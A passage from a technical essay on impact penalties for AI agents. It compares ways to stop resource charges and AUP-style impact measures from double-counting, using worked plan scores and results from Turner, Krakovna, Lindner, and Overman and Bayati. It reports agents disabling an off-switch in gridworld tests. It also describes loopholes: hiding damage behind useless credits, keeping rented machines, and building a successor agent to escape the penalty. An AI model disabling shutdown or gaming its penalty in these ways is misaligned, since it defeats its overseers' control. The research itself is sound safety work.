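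Dividing the penalty by the impact of a small reference action removes some of this arbitrariness. Turner shows that if the scale is itself a penalty of this kind, changing the units of the auxiliary rewards has no effect, because the change cancels. If the designer multiplies the task reward by a constant, she still has to multiply λ by the same constant to keep the agent's choices the same, and μ too if the objective includes a resource charge.

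Turner's reference action, making one paperclip, itself uses resources, which has a convenient consequence for double counting. Suppose the reference action affects the agent's prospects only through the resources it uses, an amount c. Its impact is then kc. Dividing D = kC + E by kc gives

D/(kc) = C/c + E/(kc)

In the new units, the overlap coefficient is 1/c. If k is the same for large and small amounts, the designer can read the coefficient off a meter without estimating any attainable utilities.

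In the credits example, k is 0.1. If the reference action uses 0.1 credits, its impact is 0.01. Buying 2 credits changes attainable utility by 0.2, which is 20 reference actions, or 10 per credit. A λ of 0.01 per reference action therefore adds 0.1 to the penalty on each credit, the same as a λ of 1 did in the old units. A designer who thinks of 0.01 as the penalty for making a paperclip may not realize that it also adds a penalty on each credit that is double the 0.05 she set through μ.

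The total penalty on a credit can also drift. To guard against a reference action with an unusually large impact, the 2018 post suggests setting the unit to the smallest nonzero impact among 50 similar actions, and then to the smallest ever calculated. A smaller unit makes every scaled penalty larger. If the unit fell from 0.01 to 0.005, the impact penalty on a credit would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 even if the weights stayed the same. The safeguard makes the agent more cautious about side effects, as Turner intended, but μ would have to fall to keep the total penalty on a credit the same.

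### Searching a grid

Another method is to train agents with many different weights and keep the best. The Box experiment used eight values of the impact weight. Testing eight values of each of the two weights would require 64 pairs. The AUP gridworlds used 6,000 episodes per agent and 50 trials per setting. At that rate, eight settings take 2.4 million episodes and 64 take 19.2 million, which is feasible for a toy grid but probably not for a large language model.

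A grid can also miss the useful range. Eight values from 0.1 to 300 are, on average, a factor of about 3.1 apart, so a useful range spanning a factor of 2.6 could fall between two of them. If the designer knows p and k, she does better by searching only the pairs that satisfy μ = p − kλ. This takes eight runs instead of 64, and she can space the values of λ more closely.

The test tasks matter as much as the number of runs. If no plan in those tasks has residual impact, every pair of weights with the same μ + λk produces the same choices, and the designer can't tell which pairs protect other people's records. The designer needs some tasks in which a plan can save resources by doing damage, as plan B does.

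*Low impact agency* (2023) calls the choice of weight an open problem even for someone who has the correct impact measure. It compares the trade-off between value and impact to the one between return and risk in investment, and suggests that an agent should perhaps avoid any action off the efficient frontier, meaning any action for which some alternative is at least as good on both counts and better on one. This rules out some plans without any weights, but which plans it rules out also depends on whether resources count separately. Judged on reward and D alone, plan B is off the frontier because A earns the same reward with less impact. If resource use is a third criterion, B is on the frontier because it uses fewer machines. A designer who counts resources only because they contribute to impact should therefore leave them out when drawing the frontier.

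### Adjusting λ while the agent works

Overman and Bayati don't fix λ in advance. In their 2026 method, a main agent considers several actions and gives each a score U. A group of overseers, which can be any programs that return a number, then score the same actions. The penalty Δ on an action is the sum, over all the overseers, of how far each one's score for that action differs from its score for a safe default. This is AUP's formula with overseers' scores in place of attainable utilities. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ. Someone or something then measures the loss ℓ, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the result was, and λ changes:

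new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. If both are 0.1, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level on average when one step in ten has a loss of 1 and the rest are harmless.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After T steps, λ has moved by η times the total loss minus ηαT in all, so the average loss must equal α plus the total change in λ divided by ηT. The average can therefore stay above α only if λ keeps rising. But there is some level, λ̄, at which the penalty outweighs any gain and the agent always takes the default action. The default does no harm, so λ falls again, and it can never exceed λ̄ by more than η. If λ starts at λ₀, no higher than λ̄ + η, this gives

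average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the average loss can exceed the target by at most 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

The method does need a default action that is always harmless, a positive penalty on every other action, and reliable measurements of the loss. Random errors that average out to zero matter less over time, but a biased judge can shift the result permanently. Overman and Bayati also say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It limits the average rate of harm, which offers little protection if a single failure is unacceptable.

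The experiments tested the method on two of the MACHIAVELLI text adventures, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw matters such as honesty and fairness. The loss counted only violations the player could have avoided.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
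|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came fairly close to the targets. The loosest target didn't reduce the reward in the first game, but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. Sonnet 4.5 also identified the violations and, through them, the default action, so the results show that the rule can hit a target as measured by one model. People might not have counted the same violations.

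Overman and Bayati also compared their rule with AUP at a fixed λ, in a gridworld where the number of animals in the agent's way varied by season. At nearly equal violation rates of about 22.5%, the agent with the adjustable λ earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed-λ agent, and its violation rate varied much less between runs. In winter, when there were few animals, the fixed-λ agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row. The adjustable agent explored more but did more harm that season. The rule limits how often the agent does harm, not how much harm it does. In the 70-step runs published for the two seasons, the adjustable agent harmed 116 animals in total and the fixed-λ agent harmed 107.

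A designer can add a resource penalty by subtracting μC from U. The bound still applies because it doesn't depend on what U contains, although λ̄ may change. The rule is therefore robust to a badly chosen μ, but it also hides the mistake, because λ adjusts until the violation rate is on target whether or not the objective penalizes resource use twice. The designer will see the error only in the plans that the agent gives up.

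### Why one λ can't correct the ratio

Adding overseers makes Δ larger, and Overman and Bayati note that λ falls to compensate. If the designer duplicates every overseer, Δ doubles, λ can settle at half its former value, and the agent makes the same choices as before. If she duplicates only one of five, that overseer has twice the influence of each of the others at every value of λ.

Adjusting the penalty's weight λ to meet a damage target does not correct for counting resources twice. Suppose an agent chooses between plan A, plan B and doing nothing at every step, and its penalty is Δ = 2C + E, which counts resources twice. Δ is 8 for A and 5.5 for B. Both plans earn 10, so the agent prefers B to A at every positive λ. Only B damages records, which counts as a loss of 1. Suppose also that a rule raises λ after each loss and lowers it after each harmless step, with a target average loss of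 10%. The agent chooses B until λ passes 1.82, then does nothing until λ falls back below that value. In the long run it damages records in one step out of ten and otherwise does nothing, for an average reward of 1. The rule meets its target, but the agent never uses plan A, which earns 10 and damages nothing. If the penalty counted resources once, Δ would be 4 for A and 4.5 for B. The agent would then prefer A to B at every positive λ, and would carry out A whenever λ was below 2.5.

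Lindner and colleagues describe the same failure without any duplication. An AI runs a chemical plant, and its impact penalty depends on the total mass of waste. Some reactions produce harmless oxygen, and others produce a smaller mass of toxic waste. With a high λ the plant shuts down, and with a low λ it may release the toxic waste. No λ in between is satisfactory, because the penalty is the same for a kilogram of oxygen as for a kilogram of poison.

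To correct a ratio, the designer has to change the weights inside the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show that their measure and Turner's both fit a general form in which each source of value has its own weight. If two signals are exact copies, the designer can give each half the weight. If a resource charge only partly duplicates the impact penalty, she can reduce μ by kq and leave λ unchanged.

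## Formulas that remove the overlap

Changing the weights leaves both terms in the objective. A designer can instead change the formula so that each unit of resource incurs only one penalty. Plans A and B can be used to test such a formula. With μ, λ and k all at 1, A scores 2 and B scores 4.5 under the joint objective, so the agent damages the records. If the designer meant to penalize each machine by 1 in total, A should score 6 and B should score 5.5.

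At least six changes to the objective could remove the overlap, and most produce exactly these scores. They differ in what the designer has to know and in how they fail. All of them assume that the designer wanted to penalize the overlap only once. The scores come from arithmetic, and nobody appears to have trained agents to compare the six changes.

### Charging only the larger penalty

The simplest change is to work out both penalties and subtract only the larger one:

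R − max(μC, λD)

Both penalties on A are 4, so the agent loses 4 instead of 8, and A scores 6. B has a resource penalty of 1 and an impact penalty of 4.5, so it scores 5.5. The designer doesn't need to know k.

The drawback is that the resource term may never affect the agent's choices. Since D = kC + E, the impact penalty is λkC + λE. If μ is at most λk and E is not negative, the impact penalty is at least as large as μC for every plan, and the agent would make the same choices without the resource term. This is the case for A and B. When μ is at most λk, the resource term can matter only if E is negative. For example, an agent might gain credits and break equipment in one action, and the two effects might cancel. D is then zero, but the agent still loses μC.

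If μ is greater than λk, the resource term does affect the score, but some damage goes unpenalized. Suppose μ is 2. Plan A now has a resource penalty of 8 and an impact penalty of 4, so it scores 2. A careless version of A that also did 4 units of residual damage would have an impact penalty of 8 and still score 2. In general, the agent can do up to (μ/λ − k)C of residual damage without lowering its score, so a plan that rents more machines can do more unpenalized damage. Resource use can also go unpenalized when a plan does damage. If μ is 1, an agent carrying out plan B could also order 3 translation credits that help with no auxiliary goal. Its resource penalty would rise from 1 to 4, which is still below the impact penalty of 4.5, so its score wouldn't change.

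Turner's 2018 proposal already took the larger of two penalties, although both of his measured impact. One compares attainable utilities immediately after an action, and the other waits until the end of the plan. Using the larger one catches effects that fade before the plan ends, such as a temporary self-improvement. *Towards a New Impact Measure* acknowledges that impact might hide in the smaller penalty and suggests halving the impact budget, which doubles the penalty. This works because twice the larger of two numbers is never less than their sum. With resources and impact, however, doubling the penalty puts A back at 2, the score it had when the agent paid for its machines twice. (B drops to 1, so the agent would at least choose A.)

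Turner takes the maximum of the two penalties separately for each action, which removes the overlap only when both fall on the same action. Suppose the designer penalizes credits when the agent acquires them and uses a decrease-only impact penalty. An agent loses 0.1 when it buys 2 credits and 0.2 when it uses them, for a total of 0.3. Taking the larger of the two penalties' totals over the whole plan would give 0.2, but the agent would then have to keep running totals as part of its state, because the penalty on its next action would depend on what it had already done.

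### Charging only residual impact

If the designer knows k, she can subtract the resource part of the impact penalty:

R − μC − λ(D − kC)

The expression in brackets is E, so A scores 10 − 4 − 0 = 6 and B scores 10 − 1 − 3.5 = 5.5. Turner made a similar separation when he calculated his unit of impact from the immediate penalty alone, to isolate the resources used to make the paperclip.

Algebraically, this is the same as keeping the joint objective and lowering μ by λk, so it depends just as heavily on the estimate of k. If she uses an estimate k̂, the agent's total penalty per unit of resource is

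μ + λ(k − k̂)

With k̂ at 0.5, each machine costs 1.5 and the agent chooses B by 5 to 4. It chooses A once k̂ is above about 0.83. An overestimate gives the agent a credit for using resources. When k̂ is 1.5, the credit is 0.5 per machine and cancels half the resource charge. When k̂ is above 2, the credit exceeds the charge, and the agent gains by renting machines and leaving them idle.

Writing the formula this way does allow one improvement over lowering μ. The designer can stop the impact term from going below zero:

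R − μC − λ max(D − k̂C, 0)

The floor helps with the agent that already has 10 computing credits and can't use any more. When its designer wanted a total penalty of 0.05 per credit, the adjusted weights instead rewarded the agent with 0.05 for every useless credit it ordered. With the floor, it loses 0.05 for each one.

The agent can now use those credits to hide damage. Suppose it is about to break equipment, with an impact of 0.2. If it orders 2 useless credits at the same time, the formula subtracts 0.2 as their supposed share of the impact, leaving zero. The agent incurs a penalty of 0.1 for the credits and avoids a penalty of 0.2 for the damage. To prevent this, the designer needs the right k for the agent's current stock (here, k = 0).

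### Exempting what the task needs

A designer may know what a job requires even if she has no idea what k is. She can then set an allowance, a, and apply the resource charge only above it:

R − μ max(C − a, 0) − λD

With an allowance of 4, neither plan has a resource penalty, so A scores 10 − 4 = 6 and B scores 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. Each of the first four machines adds 1 to the total penalty, all of it from the impact term. A fifth would add 2, because both terms apply above the allowance. The overlap remains only for use that she considers excessive. The judge in the *SysAdmin* study also drew the line at excessive use. For the agent that set out to scan DN42, nearly the whole rental would have exceeded an allowance of one small server.

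The designer has to base the allowance on what a careful plan uses. If she looks for the plan that uses the fewest machines, she will find plan B and set the allowance at one machine. Plan A then scores 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 and plan B still scores 5.5, so the agent chooses B and damages the records. For A to win, the allowance must be above 3.5 machines. But if she sets it very high, such as at 20 machines, the resource term affects neither plan and she might as well remove it.

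If the impact penalty doesn't cover a resource, the agent can use that resource up to its allowance without being penalized. An agent with an allowance of 4 translation credits has no reason to use only 2, even though the owner pays for every credit. And if each task has its own allowance, an agent can double its allowance by splitting a job into two tasks.

The designer can let the agent ask for what it needs instead of guessing every need in advance. Krakovna and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhang and others in which an agent may freely change certain features of its environment and can ask its supervisor about changing the rest. An agent with an allowance of three machines could similarly ask for a fourth, and the designer would learn from the request that the careful plan needs four.

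### Holding the resource stock fixed

Another option is to keep resources out of the impact measure from the start. After working out what an action would do, the agent's model resets the resource stock to what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and only then calculates attainable utilities. Let m₀ be that stock, and let x stand for everything else in the world. The impact penalty becomes

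D_fixed = the average, over auxiliary goals i, of |Vᵢ(x after acting, m₀) − Vᵢ(x after doing nothing, m₀)|

If the agent buys 2 credits and changes nothing else, the two values are equal, so D_fixed is zero and only the resource charge of 0.1 remains. If the damaged records matter equally at any stock, D_fixed is 0 for plan A and 3.5 for plan B, so the scores are again 6 and 5.5. The designer doesn't need to estimate k, and the method still works when the agent has more credits than it can use.

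This formula leaves out everything the agent could do with its new resources, so an agent that acquired a thousand servers would have the same D_fixed as one that acquired none. The only restraint is μC. If μ comes from a price list, a cheap resource that brings a lot of power will carry a small penalty, and free computing time from a promotional offer will carry none.

Holding the resource stock fixed in the impact term also undercounts improvements that work together. Suppose an agent with 2 credits has an average attainable utility of 0.2. Writing software that doubles what each credit can do would raise that average to 0.4, and so would buying 2 more credits. Doing both would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.6. With the stock held at 2, the impact term counts a gain of 0.2 for the software, and the resource term adds 0.1 for the credits. The total penalty is 0.3, half the agent's actual gain.

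The designer must also decide which quantities count as stock. Running time is an obvious resource, but she should leave it out of the reset because an agent gains running time by disabling its off-switch. If the model resets that time, the penalty for disabling the switch disappears.

If the list includes one resource, it must also include any others the agent can exchange for it. When an agent spends its own cash on equally useful credits, the gain and the loss cancel, so the ordinary impact penalty is zero. If the model resets the credits but not the cash, it counts the 0.2 loss of cash and ignores the credits. The resource term still adds a 0.1 penalty for the purchase, so the formula creates an overlap that didn't exist before.

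These formulas require a model in which the stock is a separate variable. The model must also assign values to situations the agent has never encountered, such as being halfway through a five-server job with one server. An agent that learned its auxiliary values from experience, as the AUP agents did, might estimate the values of such situations badly.

### Splitting gains from losses

Two pairings of a single resource price with a one-sided impact penalty avoid charging any one transaction twice. The designer can price acquisition and penalize only losses, or price consumption and penalize only gains. If D⁻ counts losses and D⁺ counts gains, the two objectives are

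R − μC(acquired) − λD⁻ and R − μC(consumed) − λD⁺

Suppose renting machines only increases what the agent can achieve, damaging records only reduces it, and the agent still has the machines when the plan ends. Under the objective that penalizes losses, A scores 10 − 4 = 6 and B scores 10 − 1 − 3.5 = 5.5.

If the agent returns the machines, however, it loses the options they gave it. The impact penalty rises by 4 for A and 1 for B, and the scores fall to 2 and 4.5, the same as under the joint objective. The agent therefore scores better by keeping machines it no longer needs, unless holding them is expensive. Lindner and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which an agent goes out shopping and leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase. People would want the agent to close the door. But under a stepwise baseline that looks ahead, it incurs the penalty for the vase when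 it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Returning a rented server is a similar kind of tidying up, and a penalty on losses actively discourages it. The designer could exempt the return of anything the agent rented during the task.

Penalizing only losses can allow beneficial side effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that, while doing something else, discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. An impact penalty that ignores whether a change is good or bad would discourage the agent from removing it. A decrease-only penalty would allow the removal, as long as it made none of the auxiliary goals harder to achieve. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) takes this approach. Its agent estimates the value of states in imagined situations, compares acting with doing nothing at that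 step, and incurs a penalty only for negative effects.

A decrease-only penalty, which ignores gains, has a drawback when someone wants to turn the agent off. Krakovna and colleagues ran the off-switch gridworld with decrease-only and absolute versions of both relative reachability and attainable utility. With the inaction baseline, in which the agent never acted, the decrease-only agents disabled the switch and the absolute agents did not. This was true for both measures, so the difference came from whether the penalty counted gains. But with the starting state as the baseline, every version left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The pattern also failed to hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of reaching the end of its episode.

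A price on acquiring resources wouldn't discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown unless the designer counted extra running time as an acquisition. Turner and colleagues also want the agent to have no reason to shut itself down. An absolute penalty discourages both behaviors, whereas a one-sided penalty discourages only one.

The objective that penalizes both consumption and gains does badly on the test plans: the agent chooses B by a wide margin, even though B damages records. If the agent rents the machines and keeps them, A has gains of 4 and scores 6. B has gains of 1 and scores 9, because the penalty doesn't count the damaged records. The scores are the same if the agent instead uses up an equivalent amount of capacity it already had, because the consumption penalty then replaces the penalty on gains.

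Turner proposed an increase-only penalty in 2020, with power in mind. *Towards a New Impact Measure* had already suggested that the agent's own goal might serve as the only auxiliary goal. He reasoned that an agent gains power in order to do better at its own task, so a penalty on becoming better able to do that task should remove the motive. His penalty was

λ × max(V after acting − V after doing nothing, 0) / (V now − Q for doing nothing)

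In this formula, V is the attainable utility of the agent's own task, and the denominator is what the agent gives up by waiting one step. The formula drops the penalty on losses because a cautious plan often means passing up some reward the agent could have earned. In the off-switch level, an agent using this formula disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the version of AUP that looks one step ahead did so at any λ up to 1.

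Krakovna objected that a penalty based on the agent's own reward can't avoid side effects even in principle. Her example was an AI rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, because reading them would make it better at its job. But if it caused a pandemic by letting a virus escape, it would incur no penalty unless the pandemic helped it earn more reward. Turner agreed that the method would do poorly in environments like SafeLife. He meant it for far more capable systems, which he thought might do harm mainly by gaining power. Krakovna was not convinced, since a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war can happen without anyone taking over the world.

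The example of plan B suggests that going back to a varied set of auxiliary goals wouldn't help, because any penalty that counts only gains ignores damage to records. Such a penalty also doesn't fully prevent the agent from gaining power. Armstrong pointed out that the agent could build a second agent that restrains the first and pursues the goal in its place. The penalty could miss this because the first agent's own ability to achieve goals need never rise. A penalty on resource use would also miss the second agent's consumption if it measured only the first agent's.

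### Replacing the charge with a cap

The last option is to drop the resource charge and set a hard cap, c:

maximize R − λD, subject to C ≤ c

With a cap of 4 or more, both plans are allowed, and A wins by 6 to 5.5.

Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for problems with limits, show why this removes the overlap. The method replaces a limit with a price, ν, for each unit of the limited quantity:

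R − λD − ν(C − c)

The multiplier ν is never negative, and it is only as large as needed to keep use within the cap. If the agent would stay within the cap anyway, ν is zero. The penalty per machine is then λk + 0 = 1, so a cap that doesn't bind can't cause double counting. If the cap does bind, ν is positive and adds to λk. It equals how much more the agent could score if the cap were one unit higher. Lindner and colleagues point out that one can also read λ as the multiplier on an implied limit on impact.

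*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes how to find a constraint's multiplier during training. The multiplier usually starts at zero, rises while the system is over the constraint's limit, and falls while the system is under it. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier stays constant.

Suppose the agent does the same job many times and may use 3 machines on average. After each job, the price ν changes by 0.1 × (C − 3), where C is the number of machines used, but ν never goes below zero. The agent prefers A, which uses 4 machines, while ν is below 1/6, and B, which uses 1, when ν is above that. Starting with ν at zero, the agent chooses A twice, which raises ν to 0.1 and then 0.2. It then chooses B, which lowers ν to zero, and the cycle repeats. The average over each cycle is exactly 3 machines. No fixed price could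 reliably hold the average there, because the agent would always rent 4 machines at prices below 1/6 and always rent 1 at prices above it. *Position* gives an example in which none of the penalty coefficients tried achieves a target of 70%.

The agent meets its cap but damages the records on every third job. If the cap of 3 applies to each job separately, the agent damages them every time, because A is ruled out and only B is left. A binding cap can therefore shift harm from resources to side effects, just as a second resource charge can. This shift is hard to notice in the usage log, because Plan B uses only 1 of the 3 allowed machines and so the cap appears to make no difference. To check, the designer has to raise the cap and see whether the agent changes its plan.

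A cap on resource use can work better than a fixed resource charge. Suppose a third plan uses 3 machines and does 1.4 units of residual damage, for a score of 10 − 4.4 = 5.6. With a cap of 3 machines per job, the agent chooses this plan over B and does less than half as much damage. Under a fixed charge, the agent would never choose the third plan, because A scores higher at charges below 1/6 and B scores higher above that.

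Krakovna and colleagues accept constraints where a designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, even though a ban on irreversible acts would rule out making an omelette. A designer can know a spending limit exactly, which favors combining a cap on resources with a penalty on impact. This combination also avoids the need for μ. But below the cap, only the impact penalty gives the agent a reason to economize. If the designer wanted a total penalty of 1.5 per machine, the agent incurs only 1. If the resource helps with no auxiliary goal, the agent incurs no penalty for using it below the cap. Machines also have to be counted against the cap as they start up, because billing data lags.

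When a cap rules out the agent's preferred plan, the agent could stop and ask instead of moving on to the next one. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high impact penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. In this case, the agent would report that its preferred plan needs a fourth machine and that its best alternative damages records. The designer could then decide whether to allow the fourth machine.

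### What each formula requires

The choice depends mostly on what the designer can find out. The scores in the table are for A and B, in that order.

| Formula | Scores | What she needs to know | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of μC and λD | 6 and 5.5 | Both penalties in the same units, totaled over the plan | C and D measure the same harm, and k is unknown |
| Residual impact only | 6 and 5.5 | k for each resource at the agent's current stock | k is stable and she can measure it again |
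| Allowance of 4 | 6 and 5.5 | How much a careful plan uses | Routine jobs with familiar needs |
| Stock held fixed | 6 and 5.5 | A model that separates the stock from everything else, and a full list of exchangeable resources | Side effects are the main worry, and μ reflects the power that resources bring |
| Price on acquisition, penalty on losses | 6 and 5.5; 2 and 4.5 if the agent returns the machines | When the agent acquires each resource, and which changes are losses | Something else protects the off-switch |
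| Price on consumption, penalty on gains | 6 and 9 | When the agent uses up each resource, and which changes are gains | Power is the main worry, and another term covers damage |
| Hard cap | 6 and 5.5 with a cap of 4; only B, at 5.5, with a cap of 3 | The most that a careful plan could need | A fixed budget, with someone available when the cap binds |
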